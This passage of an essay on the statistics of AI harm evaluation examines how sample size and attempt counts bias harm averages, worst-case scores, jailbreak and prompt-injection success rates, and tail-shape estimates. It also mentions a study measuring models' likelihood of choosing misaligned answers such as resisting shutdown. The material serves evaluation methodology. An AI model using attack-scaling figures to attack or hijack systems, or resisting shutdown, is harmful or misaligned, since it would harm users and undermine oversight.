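The three largest journals ranked 973rd, 1,888th and 2,264th, all well above the middle. Antonoyiannakis explains that a very large journal's average stays close to the average for all papers, while many small journals fall below it because rarely cited papers are so much more common than highly cited ones. Three journals is a small sample, and some of the pattern may reflect real differences in quality because editors choose what they publish, but the explanation is consistent with the lognormal calculation. A high average is bad for harm scores, so a thoroughly tested model will usually rank in the worse half when most of the other models have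 small samples. At σ = 2, a model with 1,000 outputs would look more harmful than roughly 74% of identical models with ten outputs each.

### Do small samples make a model look worse?

A model tested on a small sample can be more likely to come last in a ranking than identical models tested on more outputs, which can seem to confirm the common belief that small samples make a model look worse. Suppose an evaluator ranks 20 identical models with σ = 1, testing 19 of them on 1,000 outputs each and the other on only ten. With equal sample sizes, each model would have a 5% chance of coming last, but the model with ten outputs comes last about 35% of the time. If ten of the 20 models had only ten outputs each, one of those ten would come last in about 99% of rankings.

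In the first example, the model with ten outputs ranks as the safest of the 20 about half the time, more often than it ranks last. The gap between the two is larger at σ = 2, because the model's average falls below its true mean in more tests. Even so, a reader who looked only at the bottom of such rankings would keep finding models with small samples there.

Whether a small sample understates or overstates a model's harm depends partly on how the evaluator chose the model. If the evaluator chose it before the test, the sample will more often understate its harm than overstate it. If the evaluator singles it out because it scored worst, and the models are in fact similar, its average harm score is probably too high, and the exaggeration is likely to be larger when the average is based on fewer outputs.

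## Which summary scores change with the number of samples?

The expected value of an average harm score is the same for ten outputs as for ten thousand, but several other summaries that evaluators publish have expected values that change with the number of outputs. If an evaluator compares two identical models on one of these summaries but samples more outputs from one model than from the other, the same model will tend to look worse each time the comparison is repeated.

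### The worst output

The highest score in a sample is the simplest example of a summary that changes with sample size. Suppose an evaluator draws n outputs from one model and m from an identical one. Each of the n + m outputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the first model has it with probability n/(n + m). If the first model has 100 outputs and the second has 10, the first has the highest score about 91% of the time. This is true for any distribution of scores as long as there are no ties, but ties can occur on a scale with a maximum score because both samples may reach it.

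The size of the gap does depend on the distribution. For lognormal scores, the typical (median) highest score, as a multiple of the model's median score, is:

| Outputs in the sample | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 24.5 | 599 |

These figures never level off, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. "The worst output" is therefore a well-defined quantity to estimate only for a stated number of outputs. RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark for toxic text, used 25 continuations of each prompt from each model. Its "expected maximum toxicity" is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Adding prompts makes this average more precise, but it still measures the worst of 25 continuations, so it can't be compared with a figure for the worst of 100.

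An evaluator who already has unequal samples can still compare the models fairly. With 100 outputs from one model and ten from the other, the evaluator can repeatedly pick ten of the 100 at random, take the highest score from each set, and compare the average of those scores with the other model's highest score.

### Any success in K attempts

When a judge marks outputs only as harmful or not, the worst of K outputs is harmful if at least one of them is. In many attack success rates, a request likewise counts as answered if any of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

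Sampling more responses can raise a model's measured attack success rate about as much as using an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study and sampled 50 responses to each, with output randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for the same unaltered requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but repeated sampling alone could produce most of the attack's apparent gain.

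#### Why the rates grow at different speeds

Two models with the same one-attempt rate can have very different rates over many attempts. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, while another always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. Both have a one-attempt rate of 10%. Over ten attempts, the first model complies at least once with about 65% of requests, while the second still complies with 10%.

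Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this within a single model. When they made Llama 2's outputs more random, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose. More requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a formula. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large K, the share of requests that withstand all K attempts is then approximately

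c × K^(−b),

where c and b are constants that the evaluator estimates from the data. A low b means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so the attack success rate climbs slowly. With b = 0.4, for example, halving the share of requests that hold out takes almost six times as many attempts. In one of their simulated cases, the average one-attempt rate is 9%, and the rate over 100 attempts is roughly 74%. If all requests were equally difficult, it would be almost 100%.

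Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate over 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that, of two attack methods used against GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts. Using the same number of attempts for each side of a comparison removes the sampling artifact, but the ranking can still depend on which number the evaluator picks.

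Results for commercial models also suggest that the difficulty of requests varies widely. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. This calculation is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, so an evaluator can't use it to convert one published rate into another.

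#### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attack methods reversed when they changed the number of attempts. They tested both methods on 50 requests to Vicuna, an open model. When one method could generate up to 25 responses per request and the other only one, the method with more attempts led by 32 percentage points. When both could generate up to five, that same method trailed by 50 points.

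The first method also went from five separate searches per request to one, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone. Extra responses could account for much of the second method's improvement, since five independent attempts at its original 32% success rate would succeed at least once about 85% of the time. Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

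Their results also show that a judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. They sent Llama 2 the same 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, while a language model that assessed the content did so for half of them. With a single response per request, both judges had counted none. Some of the 100 responses were incoherent or off topic, and a judge that only checks for refusal phrases can count those as successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, it would flag at least one of 100 responses for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

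#### Reporting both rates

Some developers now report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, using 129 web environments with ten attempts in each. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives the per-attempt rates without safeguards, including 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview.

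The per-attempt and per-scenario rates don't determine each other. Mythos Preview's per-attempt rate of 5.9% is about 76 successes in 1,290 attempts. Those successes could have come from as few as eight environments or as many as 76, so the per-scenario rate could be anywhere from 6% to 59%.

The number of attempts also matters when readers compare reports. Another VentureBeat article says that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, in a test where the model operated a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Opus 4.5's 63% comes from a different test with half as many attempts, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that the newer model is easier to attack.

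Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how much the per-attempt and per-scenario success rates can differ for one model. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam, an open-weight model. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any subject area. However, the attacker succeeded at least once in most of the scenarios for cyberattacks, influence operations, other harmful content and prompt injection, and in fewer than half of those for biology and chemistry. A reader who saw only the per-attempt rates would conclude that Beam resisted attacks well in every area.

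Per-attempt success rates depend on the number of attempts if the attacker stops after the first success, but not if every scenario gets the same number. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average one-attempt rate is 25%. If the attacker stops on success, an easy scenario takes about two attempts and a hard one uses up the full allowance. About 8% of all attempts then succeed with a limit of ten attempts per scenario, but only 0.5% succeed with a limit of 200, so the model looks 17 times safer even though only the limit changed.

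An evaluator who records every attempt, without stopping early, can work out the rate for any smaller number. If c of n attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that K of them picked at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With three successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 27%. Averaged over requests, this is an unbiased estimate of the success rate over K attempts, provided that the attempts on each request are independent. It makes a model with 100 attempts per request comparable with one that had ten.

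### The worst 5% of outputs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average of the worst 5% of scores, is less sensitive to sample size than the single worst score, because it averages more scores as the sample grows. It averages five scores in a sample of 100 and 50 in a sample of 1,000. In a sample of 20, it uses only one score, so it equals the maximum.

CVaR still has a downward bias in small samples. Suppose 200 outputs are split at random into two sets of 100. The CVaR of all 200 is the average score of the ten worst outputs, while the mean of the two halves' CVaRs is the average score of the five worst from each half. No ten outputs can average more than the ten worst, so the full set's CVaR is never below the mean of the halves' CVaRs, and it is often above it. The expected CVaR therefore rises towards the true value as the sample size grows.

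For lognormal scores, this bias lowers the expected CVaR of 100 outputs by only about 3% at both σ = 1 and σ = 2. But as with the ordinary average, the typical result can be much lower than the expected one. At σ = 2, the CVaR of a typical sample is roughly 30% too low with 100 outputs and 59% too low with 20.

Noise is a bigger problem for CVaR. At σ = 1 with 100 outputs, the standard error of CVaR is about 30% of its true value, compared with 13% for the mean. At σ = 2, they are about 110% and 73%. CVaR focuses on severe harm, but at σ = 1 an evaluator needs several times as many outputs to estimate it with the same relative error as the mean.

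Abhishek and colleagues gave all 11 models the same prompts, so the sample sizes are equal. CVaR uses only the worst 5% of each model's scores, about 45 per model, and ranges from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the researchers redrew the prompts at random 10,000 times, they could separate 80% of the pairs of models on CVaR. A different test, which used all of the scores, separated 87%.

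They argue that averages hide the differences between models' worst cases, but their results support this only weakly. Ranking the 11 models by mean instead of CVaR would change the order of just one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The means are also proportionally more spread out. The highest is about 14 times the lowest, compared with five times for CVaR.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) combines eight automatic measures into one quality score for each output. It then averages the scores of the worst outputs for every fraction from near zero to 100%, which avoids choosing a single fraction such as 5%. One model clearly beats another if its average is better at every fraction. The average at 100% is the ordinary mean, so a clear winner must also have the better mean. Few comparisons are this clear-cut, so the paper ranks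 models by how far each pair departs from this ideal.

In Nitsure and colleagues' main example, with 5,000 samples, the model Flan-T5 ranked close to last by this method but sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats the others. A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so a disastrous output counts no more than a slightly worse one. The example is a good argument against win rates, but it doesn't show that the mean would have missed Flan-T5's failures. The paper's significance tests assume scores with fixed upper and lower limits, so they don't directly apply to lognormal harm scores, which have no maximum.

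### Averaging before taking logarithms

When scores are very skewed, evaluators sometimes use the geometric mean, the exponential of the average logarithm. For lognormal scores, it estimates the median, exp(μ). A single extreme output changes the geometric mean far less than it changes the ordinary mean.

The geometric mean changes with group size if the evaluator averages scores in groups first. As the groups grow, the typical group average rises towards the true mean, so the geometric mean of the averages rises from exp(μ) towards exp(μ + σ²/2), even though the outputs are the same. The total rise is 65% at σ = 1, and at σ = 2 the geometric mean ends up 7.4 times as high.

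Doctor and Gilbert, in *Two Studies in Variability for Soil Concentrations*, measured this effect in radioactive soil from the Nevada Test Site. They mixed soil from one location and took 20 portions of each of five sizes, from 1 to 100 grams. The coefficient of variation in americium concentration fell from 79% for 1-gram portions to 9% for 100-gram portions. This is close to the tenfold drop we would expect if each 100-gram portion averaged 100 independent 1-gram portions. The geometric mean was about 16% higher for the largest portions than for the smallest, while the ordinary mean did not change systematically with size.

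If the 1-gram concentrations had been exactly lognormal, the rise would have been about 27%. The measured rise is compatible with this prediction but would be weak evidence by itself, because with only 20 portions the geometric mean at 1 gram has a standard error of around 16%. The other sizes add some support. The larger portions had the higher geometric mean in nine of the ten possible comparisons, although these comparisons share data.

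In AI evaluations, a conversation can correspond to the soil portion. Suppose an evaluator scores every reply, averages the scores within each conversation and then takes the geometric mean over conversations. Two models' replies have the same score distribution, with σ = 1, but one model's conversations contain one reply each and the other's contain ten. The model with the longer conversations will appear about 50% more harmful, and adding conversations won't remove the difference. A median over conversations has the same problem, as does a test that compares the logarithms of the conversation averages.

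That figure applies when the replies in a conversation are independent. Usually, though, a harmful conversation contains several harmful replies, which makes the effect smaller. If every reply in a conversation had the same score, the effect would vanish. Evaluators can avoid it by taking the log of each reply's score before averaging, or by using the ordinary mean.

The number of scores has a separate and usually smaller effect on the geometric mean. The expected geometric mean of n independent lognormal scores is exp(μ + σ²/(2n)), which falls towards the true value, exp(μ), as n grows. At σ = 2, it is 22% too high with ten scores and 2% too high with 100. The geometric mean therefore makes the model with fewer scores look more harmful in expectation, unlike the worst output or CVaR.

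## Do measured AI harm scores follow a lognormal distribution?

The calculations so far assume that harm scores are lognormal, but the published evidence for this is thin. *ERRORQUAKE* compared the lognormal with four other distributions on the severity of errors from 21 models, and it was not the best fit for any model. Toxicity scores, by contrast, look roughly lognormal until they reach the top of their scale. Another study fitted a lognormal curve to a different quantity, related to the chance that a prompt elicits harmful behavior, and the curve usually made the worst prompts look safer than they were.

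### How to compare distributions

Any set of positive scores has a best-fitting lognormal distribution. Its μ and σ are simply the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the scores, so fitting the curve proves nothing by itself. Researchers instead fit several kinds of distribution to the same scores and compare their likelihoods. The likelihood is the probability that a fitted distribution gives to the scores actually observed. Distributions with more parameters can bend further to match the data, so a common measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), penalizes them:

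BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L),

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of scores and L the likelihood. Lower is better. With 5,500 scores, an extra parameter has to raise ln(L) by at least 4.3 to be worth adding. Vuong's test then checks whether the winner's lead over the runner-up is larger than chance would explain.

The best-fitting of the candidate distributions may still fit badly. A lognormal variable is always positive and has no maximum, but many outputs score exactly zero for harm, and most harm scales have a maximum. Because of the zeros, researchers usually fit only the positive scores.

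### Error severity on a scale from 0 to 4

*ERRORQUAKE* tested models on 10,000 factual questions in eight subject areas. Two judges from a pool of other language models gave each answer a severity score from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. An answer scores 1 if it is essentially correct but gets a detail wrong, 3 if its central claim is wrong, and 4 if the model invented much of it, for example by describing a court case that never happened. If the two scores were within a point of each other, the final score was their average. Otherwise a third judge scored the answer, and the final score was the median of the three.

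The paper fitted five distributions to each model's errors, leaving out the correct answers.

| Distribution | Number of models it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Stretched exponential | 13 |
| Truncated power law | 4 |
| Exponential | 4 |
| Lognormal | 0 |
| Power law | 0 |

A stretched exponential gives the chance of a score above x as exp(−(x/λ)^k). Large values become rare more slowly than under an ordinary exponential if k is below 1, and faster if k is above 1. A truncated power law starts as a power law and then falls off exponentially. The best-fitting distribution was decisively better than the others for 17 of the 21 models. The paper's discussion says that "stretched-exponential and lognormal fits" predominate, but its results contain no lognormal fits.

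The paper calls these distributions heavy-tailed, mainly because a curve other than the exponential fitted 17 of them best. But its own figures suggest that the tails are not heavy. It measures each model's tail slope, b, by assuming that the number of errors of severity m or more is proportional to 10^(−bm). With b = 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point, and a lower b means a heavier tail. As the starting score of the fit rises, b stays the same for an exponential distribution and falls for a heavy-tailed one. For Ministral-14B, however, b rises from 0.53 when the fit starts at 0.5 to 0.80 at 1.5 and 1.12 at 2.5. All 14 models for which the paper gives both values have a higher b when the fit starts at 1.5 than when it starts at 0.5.

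So on this scale, the most severe errors are rarer than they would be under an exponential distribution. A lognormal tail is heavier than an exponential one, which is probably why the lognormal was never the best fit.

But the scores work more like earthquake magnitudes, which are logarithmic, than like amounts of harm. The paper says that the consequences of a wrong date and of a fabricated court ruling differ by orders of magnitude, yet the scores of any two errors differ by at most a factor of eight. The paper also borrows its slope from the earthquake scale. If each added point multiplies harm by a fixed factor, the scores are logarithms of harm, and harm is lognormal if the scores follow a normal distribution.

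The scores of at least two models are roughly consistent with lognormal harm. The published error rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B lie close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of just under 0.9 points, if we treat correct answers as the part of the curve below 0.5. If each extra point meant ten times the harm, the σ of the lognormal distribution would be about 2, and if it meant three times the harm, about 1. Nobody has measured how much more harm each extra point represents, so we can't tell from the study whether the harm behind the scores is lognormal.

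### Do the models' tail slopes differ?

An evaluator also needs to know whether models differ in the shape of their tails. *ERRORQUAKE* mainly claims that many pairs of models with similar accuracy do. It reports 85 such pairs based on what are supposedly human ratings, or 31 with language models as judges. A pair counts if the two error rates are within five percentage points of each other and the 95% confidence intervals for b do not overlap.

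The human ratings described in the paper could not have produced 85 such pairs. Three people rated 519 answers from 15 of the models, about 35 answers per model. Fifteen models form only 105 pairs, and even if all 35 answers counted toward the slope, the confidence interval around a slope of 1 would be about ±0.33, too wide to separate most models. The paper also mentions human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix it refers readers to contains only results from the language-model judges. The slopes in its main example, 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B, are identical to the judge-based slopes elsewhere in the paper. The count of 31 is therefore safer to rely on.

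That count depends on judges who often disagreed. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are unrelated, was 0.37 for single judges and 0.55 for the average of two. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges scored 11 at 2.5 or higher, and a human rater agreed on only two of them. If this is typical, most of the measured tail consists of judges' mistakes. Slopes based on human ratings and on judges' scores ranked 15 models in a similar order, which supports the paper, but their rank correlation of 0.89 is surprisingly high for 35 ratings per model.

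The paper's table of slopes reproduces the 31 pairs exactly. The more basic problem, also visible in the table, is that only three of those pairs compare two models over the same range of scores. An automatic rule chose the starting score separately for each model's fit. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-2-27B, the fit starts at 0.5 and covers every error, while for the other 19 models it starts at 2.0 or higher. Slopes get steeper further up the scale, so this difference alone makes those two models look heavier-tailed than the rest. One of the two appears in 19 of the 31 pairs, and another nine pairs also compare fits with different starting scores.

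DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, the main example, are one of the mismatched pairs. Each model made 17 errors of severity 3 or more in about 4,000 answers. If both fits start at 2.5, the published rates give slopes of 0.93 and 1.12, which differ by about one standard error.

Some differences between models probably are real. When the paper used the same starting score for every model, it found 22 pairs of models that differed at 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5, but only two at 3.0, where few errors remain. Differences also became more common when the paper required more errors in each model's fitted range. As the minimum rose from 30 errors to 200, the share of possible pairs that differed rose from 14% to 28%. The number of such pairs fell from 30 to 10 as the number of eligible models fell from 21 to nine.

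### Toxicity scores and the 2,000-prompt result

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) also asked whether tail shape can distinguish models, and took more care to rule out false positives. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The Detoxify classifier then scored each completion from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that it was toxic.

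Zhou measured tail shape with the tail index ξ. For a power law, ξ is 1/α, where α is the exponent used earlier for the sex surveys, so a higher ξ means a heavier tail. An exponential tail has ξ = 0, and a negative ξ implies an upper limit on the scores. To estimate ξ, Zhou kept only the scores above a high threshold, such as the 95th percentile, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to them. This family of curves covers all three cases.

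Before running the full test, Zhou fixed five conditions that a pair of models must meet:

- Their mean scores are nearly equal.
- The averages of their worst 10% of scores are nearly equal.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- The fitted curve matches those scores.
- The index stays within 0.05 of its value when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points.

A pair that meets all five criteria counts as different in tail shape only if the confidence intervals for ξ do not overlap and the two estimates differ by more than 0.10.

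A pilot with 2,000 prompts showed why the third condition is necessary. It compared one model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without random noise added to its internal representation of the prompt. The index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a gap of 0.28. The fitted curves passed the goodness-of-fit test, so the test did not reveal a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of 0.009.

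The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold in each condition. The standard error of ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold, so a gap of 0.28 was only about one standard error. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of a given size, each condition needs at least

n = 15.7 × (1 + ξ)² / gap².

For a gap of 0.10 and an index near zero, this is 1,570 scores above the threshold, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. At an index of 0.9, like those in the pilot, it would be about 113,000 prompts, and few safety tests are that large.

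#### What the ceiling hides

With all 30,000 prompts, the four models' indices at the 95th percentile were between 0.91 and 1.21, which would normally mean very heavy tails, but the fitted curve failed the goodness-of-fit test for three of the models. The smallest index would also be believable only if the scores kept rising, and Detoxify's scores stop at 1. A violent threat in a story, a rant about football and a quoted argument all scored between 0.995 and 0.998. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, 14% of the top 1% of scores were above 0.9, and the index dropped to −1.01 at the 99th percentile.

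Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, the curve now fitted all four models, and the indices were between −0.18 and 0. Zhou concludes that the tails are light and that the upper limit on the original scores caused the earlier heavy-tailed readings.

Besides removing the ceiling, the logit transformation is almost the same as taking the logarithm when scores are small. The average score in the pilot was about 0.003, where the logit and the logarithm are both about −5.8. So for most outputs Zhou was in effect taking logarithms. The logarithms of lognormal scores follow a normal distribution, which has a light tail, so we would expect a light tail on the logit scale if the scores were lognormal until they approached the ceiling.

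We would also expect this from a power law with a ceiling. Without a ceiling, the logarithms of power-law values follow an exponential distribution, for which ξ is zero. The logarithms of lognormal values follow a normal distribution, whose top 1% gives a ξ of about −0.09. All four of Zhou's confidence intervals include −0.09 and two exclude zero, which slightly favors the lognormal. The evidence is weak because Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing the results, the estimates changed considerably from one threshold to the next, and each estimate describes only the top 300 or so of 30,000 scores.

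The earlier tail index estimates of about 0.9 do not rule out a lognormal distribution either. In theory, a lognormal with no ceiling has a tail index of ξ = 0, but estimates approach 0 so slowly as the threshold rises that a fit above the 95th percentile still gives about 0.9 when σ = 2.5.

Zhou's pilot also gives a rough estimate of the log-spread. Without added noise, the most toxic tenth of Qwen2.5-3B's completions accounted for 76% of its total toxicity score. The top tenth of a lognormal distribution has the same share when σ is about 2, so the earlier examples with σ = 2 are realistic for this kind of score, at least below the ceiling. However, a Detoxify score is a classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a text can score high without being very harmful.

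#### Comparing the four models

Zhou found no difference in tail shape that met all the conditions. At the 97th percentile, the tail shapes of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to differ by 0.139, with non-overlapping confidence intervals, but the difference disappeared at neighboring thresholds. *ERRORQUAKE* has the same weakness, since its slopes depended on where each fit started.

The negative result is also limited because only one of the six pairs had similar enough means and worst-case averages to be tested. That pair's gap at the 99th percentile was 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and in Zhou's simulations the rules detect a true gap of 0.10 less than half the time. The four models could still differ in tail shape by an amount that this test would miss.

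Zhou also scored the same completions by how improbable they were under another language model. On these scores, the generalized Pareto curve failed for every model. Many of the highest scores came from fragments of code and website boilerplate, which are a different kind of text rather than an extreme version of ordinary text. Harm scores could have the same problem if, say, insults and instructions for making weapons are scored on one scale. A single distribution, lognormal or otherwise, might not fit both.

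### Fitting a lognormal to the chance of harm

Work on forecasting rare failures also uses a lognormal curve, but to describe prompts instead of outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts from a test of 100 to 1,000. They generated prompts seeking information about 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances, and used four Anthropic models. For each prompt, they calculated p, the probability that the model would give a specific harmful answer.

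Their baseline assumes that −log p, rather than p itself, is lognormal. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.7 for a prompt that succeeds half the time and 13.8 for one that succeeds once in a million attempts. The riskiest prompts have the smallest values, so the forecast depends on the lower tail of the lognormal curve. The sampling effect in a harm average comes from the upper tail, so this study doesn't test it directly.

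The alternative came from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), that rises with risk, and took the ten highest scores in the test. They assumed that the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, fitted that relationship to the ten prompts, and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. The lognormal baseline instead fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts.

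| | Lognormal baseline | Extreme-value method |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that underestimated the worst prompt's p | 72% | 34% |
| Average error, in powers of ten | 2.4 | 1.7 |

An error of 2.4 powers of ten means the baseline's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 250, compared with about 50 for the extreme-value method. When the test grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, the baseline's average error fell by only 0.08, while the extreme-value method's fell by 0.68. Ten times as many prompts would have reduced sampling noise, so the baseline's main problem was probably that its curve had the wrong shape.

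The two methods also use different data. Ordinary prompts largely determine the baseline's curve, while the extreme-value method ignores them. A lognormal fitted only to the riskiest prompts might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against extrapolating from ordinary cases to extreme ones than against the lognormal itself. An evaluator who estimates σ from mostly mild outputs would risk the same extrapolation error.

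The baseline sometimes did about as well as the extreme-value method. In a second experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. The baseline's average error in predicting the highest probability of the misaligned answer was 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the extreme-value method. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods had similar errors.

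### Capability scores

Most capability benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, so a single answer can't dominate the average. The closest thing to a capability measure with a very wide range is the time horizon from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software and research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours, over 70,000 times as long.

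The time horizon avoids the problem of a few huge values because METR does not average the task lengths. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an ordinary logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

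METR calculates confidence intervals by resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, then refitting the curve. In January 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval 170 to 729) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (95% interval 117 to 480). Both intervals run from a little over half the estimate to a little over twice it, and they overlap so much that the order of the two models is uncertain. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

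A few tasks can still change a result a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in March, but that time horizon fell to just over seven hours when METR (2026) removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of long research tasks on which the model did very well. This happened because the test has too few long tasks, a shortage that can distort a capability score even without a heavy-tailed distribution.

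The curve can also be misleading because it has only two parameters. Getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% time horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limits. The improvement flattens the whole curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on easy tasks.

The lognormal distribution METR found in this work describes people's completion times rather than AI models. When several people complete the same task, their times differ from the task's typical time by a roughly lognormal factor, with a log-spread of 0.78. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, METR relies on expert estimates, which have a log-spread of about 1.05. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, just as the worst-ranked of many similar models is likely to have an exaggerated harm score. METR calculated that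 correcting for this might lower the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

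## What changes when harm is not lognormal?

Two identical models with equal samples are equally likely to look worse, whatever the distribution of their scores. The sample average is also unbiased as long as the true mean is finite. But the shape of the distribution determines how noisy the averages are, how fast the noise shrinks, and whether a model keeps looking worse as its sample grows.

### Scores with a ceiling

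Many judges score harm from 0 to 1, which limits how far one output can move an average. A score in this range is never smaller than its own square, so if the true mean is m, the average squared score is at most m and the variance is at most m − m². Dividing by m² gives

CV² ≤ (1 − m)/m.

CV² reaches this limit when every output scores exactly 0 or 1. With m = 0.3, the limit is 2.3, slightly above the 1.72 of a lognormal with σ = 1. With m = 0.003, roughly the average toxicity score in Zhou's pilot, the limit is 332, about six times the lognormal value at σ = 2. The standard error of an average of 100 outputs is at most 15% of the true mean when m is 0.3, but can reach 182% when m is 0.003. A ceiling on scores therefore guarantees low noise only when harm is common, and safety tests mostly look for rare harm.

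A ceiling on the scale can also change the quantity being estimated. Suppose two models do the same average harm, one with σ = 1 and the other with σ = 2, and the scale stops at five times that average, so anything worse gets the top score. As the samples grow, the measured averages settle at 95% of the true mean for the model with σ = 1 and 60% for the one with σ = 2. The model with the rarer, more severe outputs therefore looks more than a third less harmful, and scoring more outputs makes the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

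Insurance claims have the same defect because they don't show how far a loss exceeded the policy's limit. This is partly why Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) measured the size of cyber incidents by counting victims instead of adding up insured losses in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*.

### Coarse scales

A rubric with only a few steps caps harm scores and compresses the differences below the cap. Suppose each step on a scale from 1 to 4 represents ten times as much harm as the step before, and an evaluator scores 100 outputs from each of two models, C and D.

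| | Score 1 (harm 1) | Score 2 (harm 10) | Score 3 (harm 100) | Score 4 (harm 1,000) | Average score | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 1.50 | 13.6 |
| Model D | 90 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1.17 | 32.5 |

C looks worse on the rubric, but D did more than twice as much harm. The rubric result also looks far more certain, because the gap in average score is 3.7 standard errors, while the gap in average harm is 1.1. D's average harm depends almost entirely on three outputs, and about one in 20 new samples would contain no output that severe.

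The reversal depends on how much harm each step represents. If each step meant three times the harm of the one before, C would be worse on both measures. The order flips when the factor passes about 4.3. An evaluator who averages rubric scores needs to know the factor roughly before drawing conclusions about total harm, but rubrics rarely state it.

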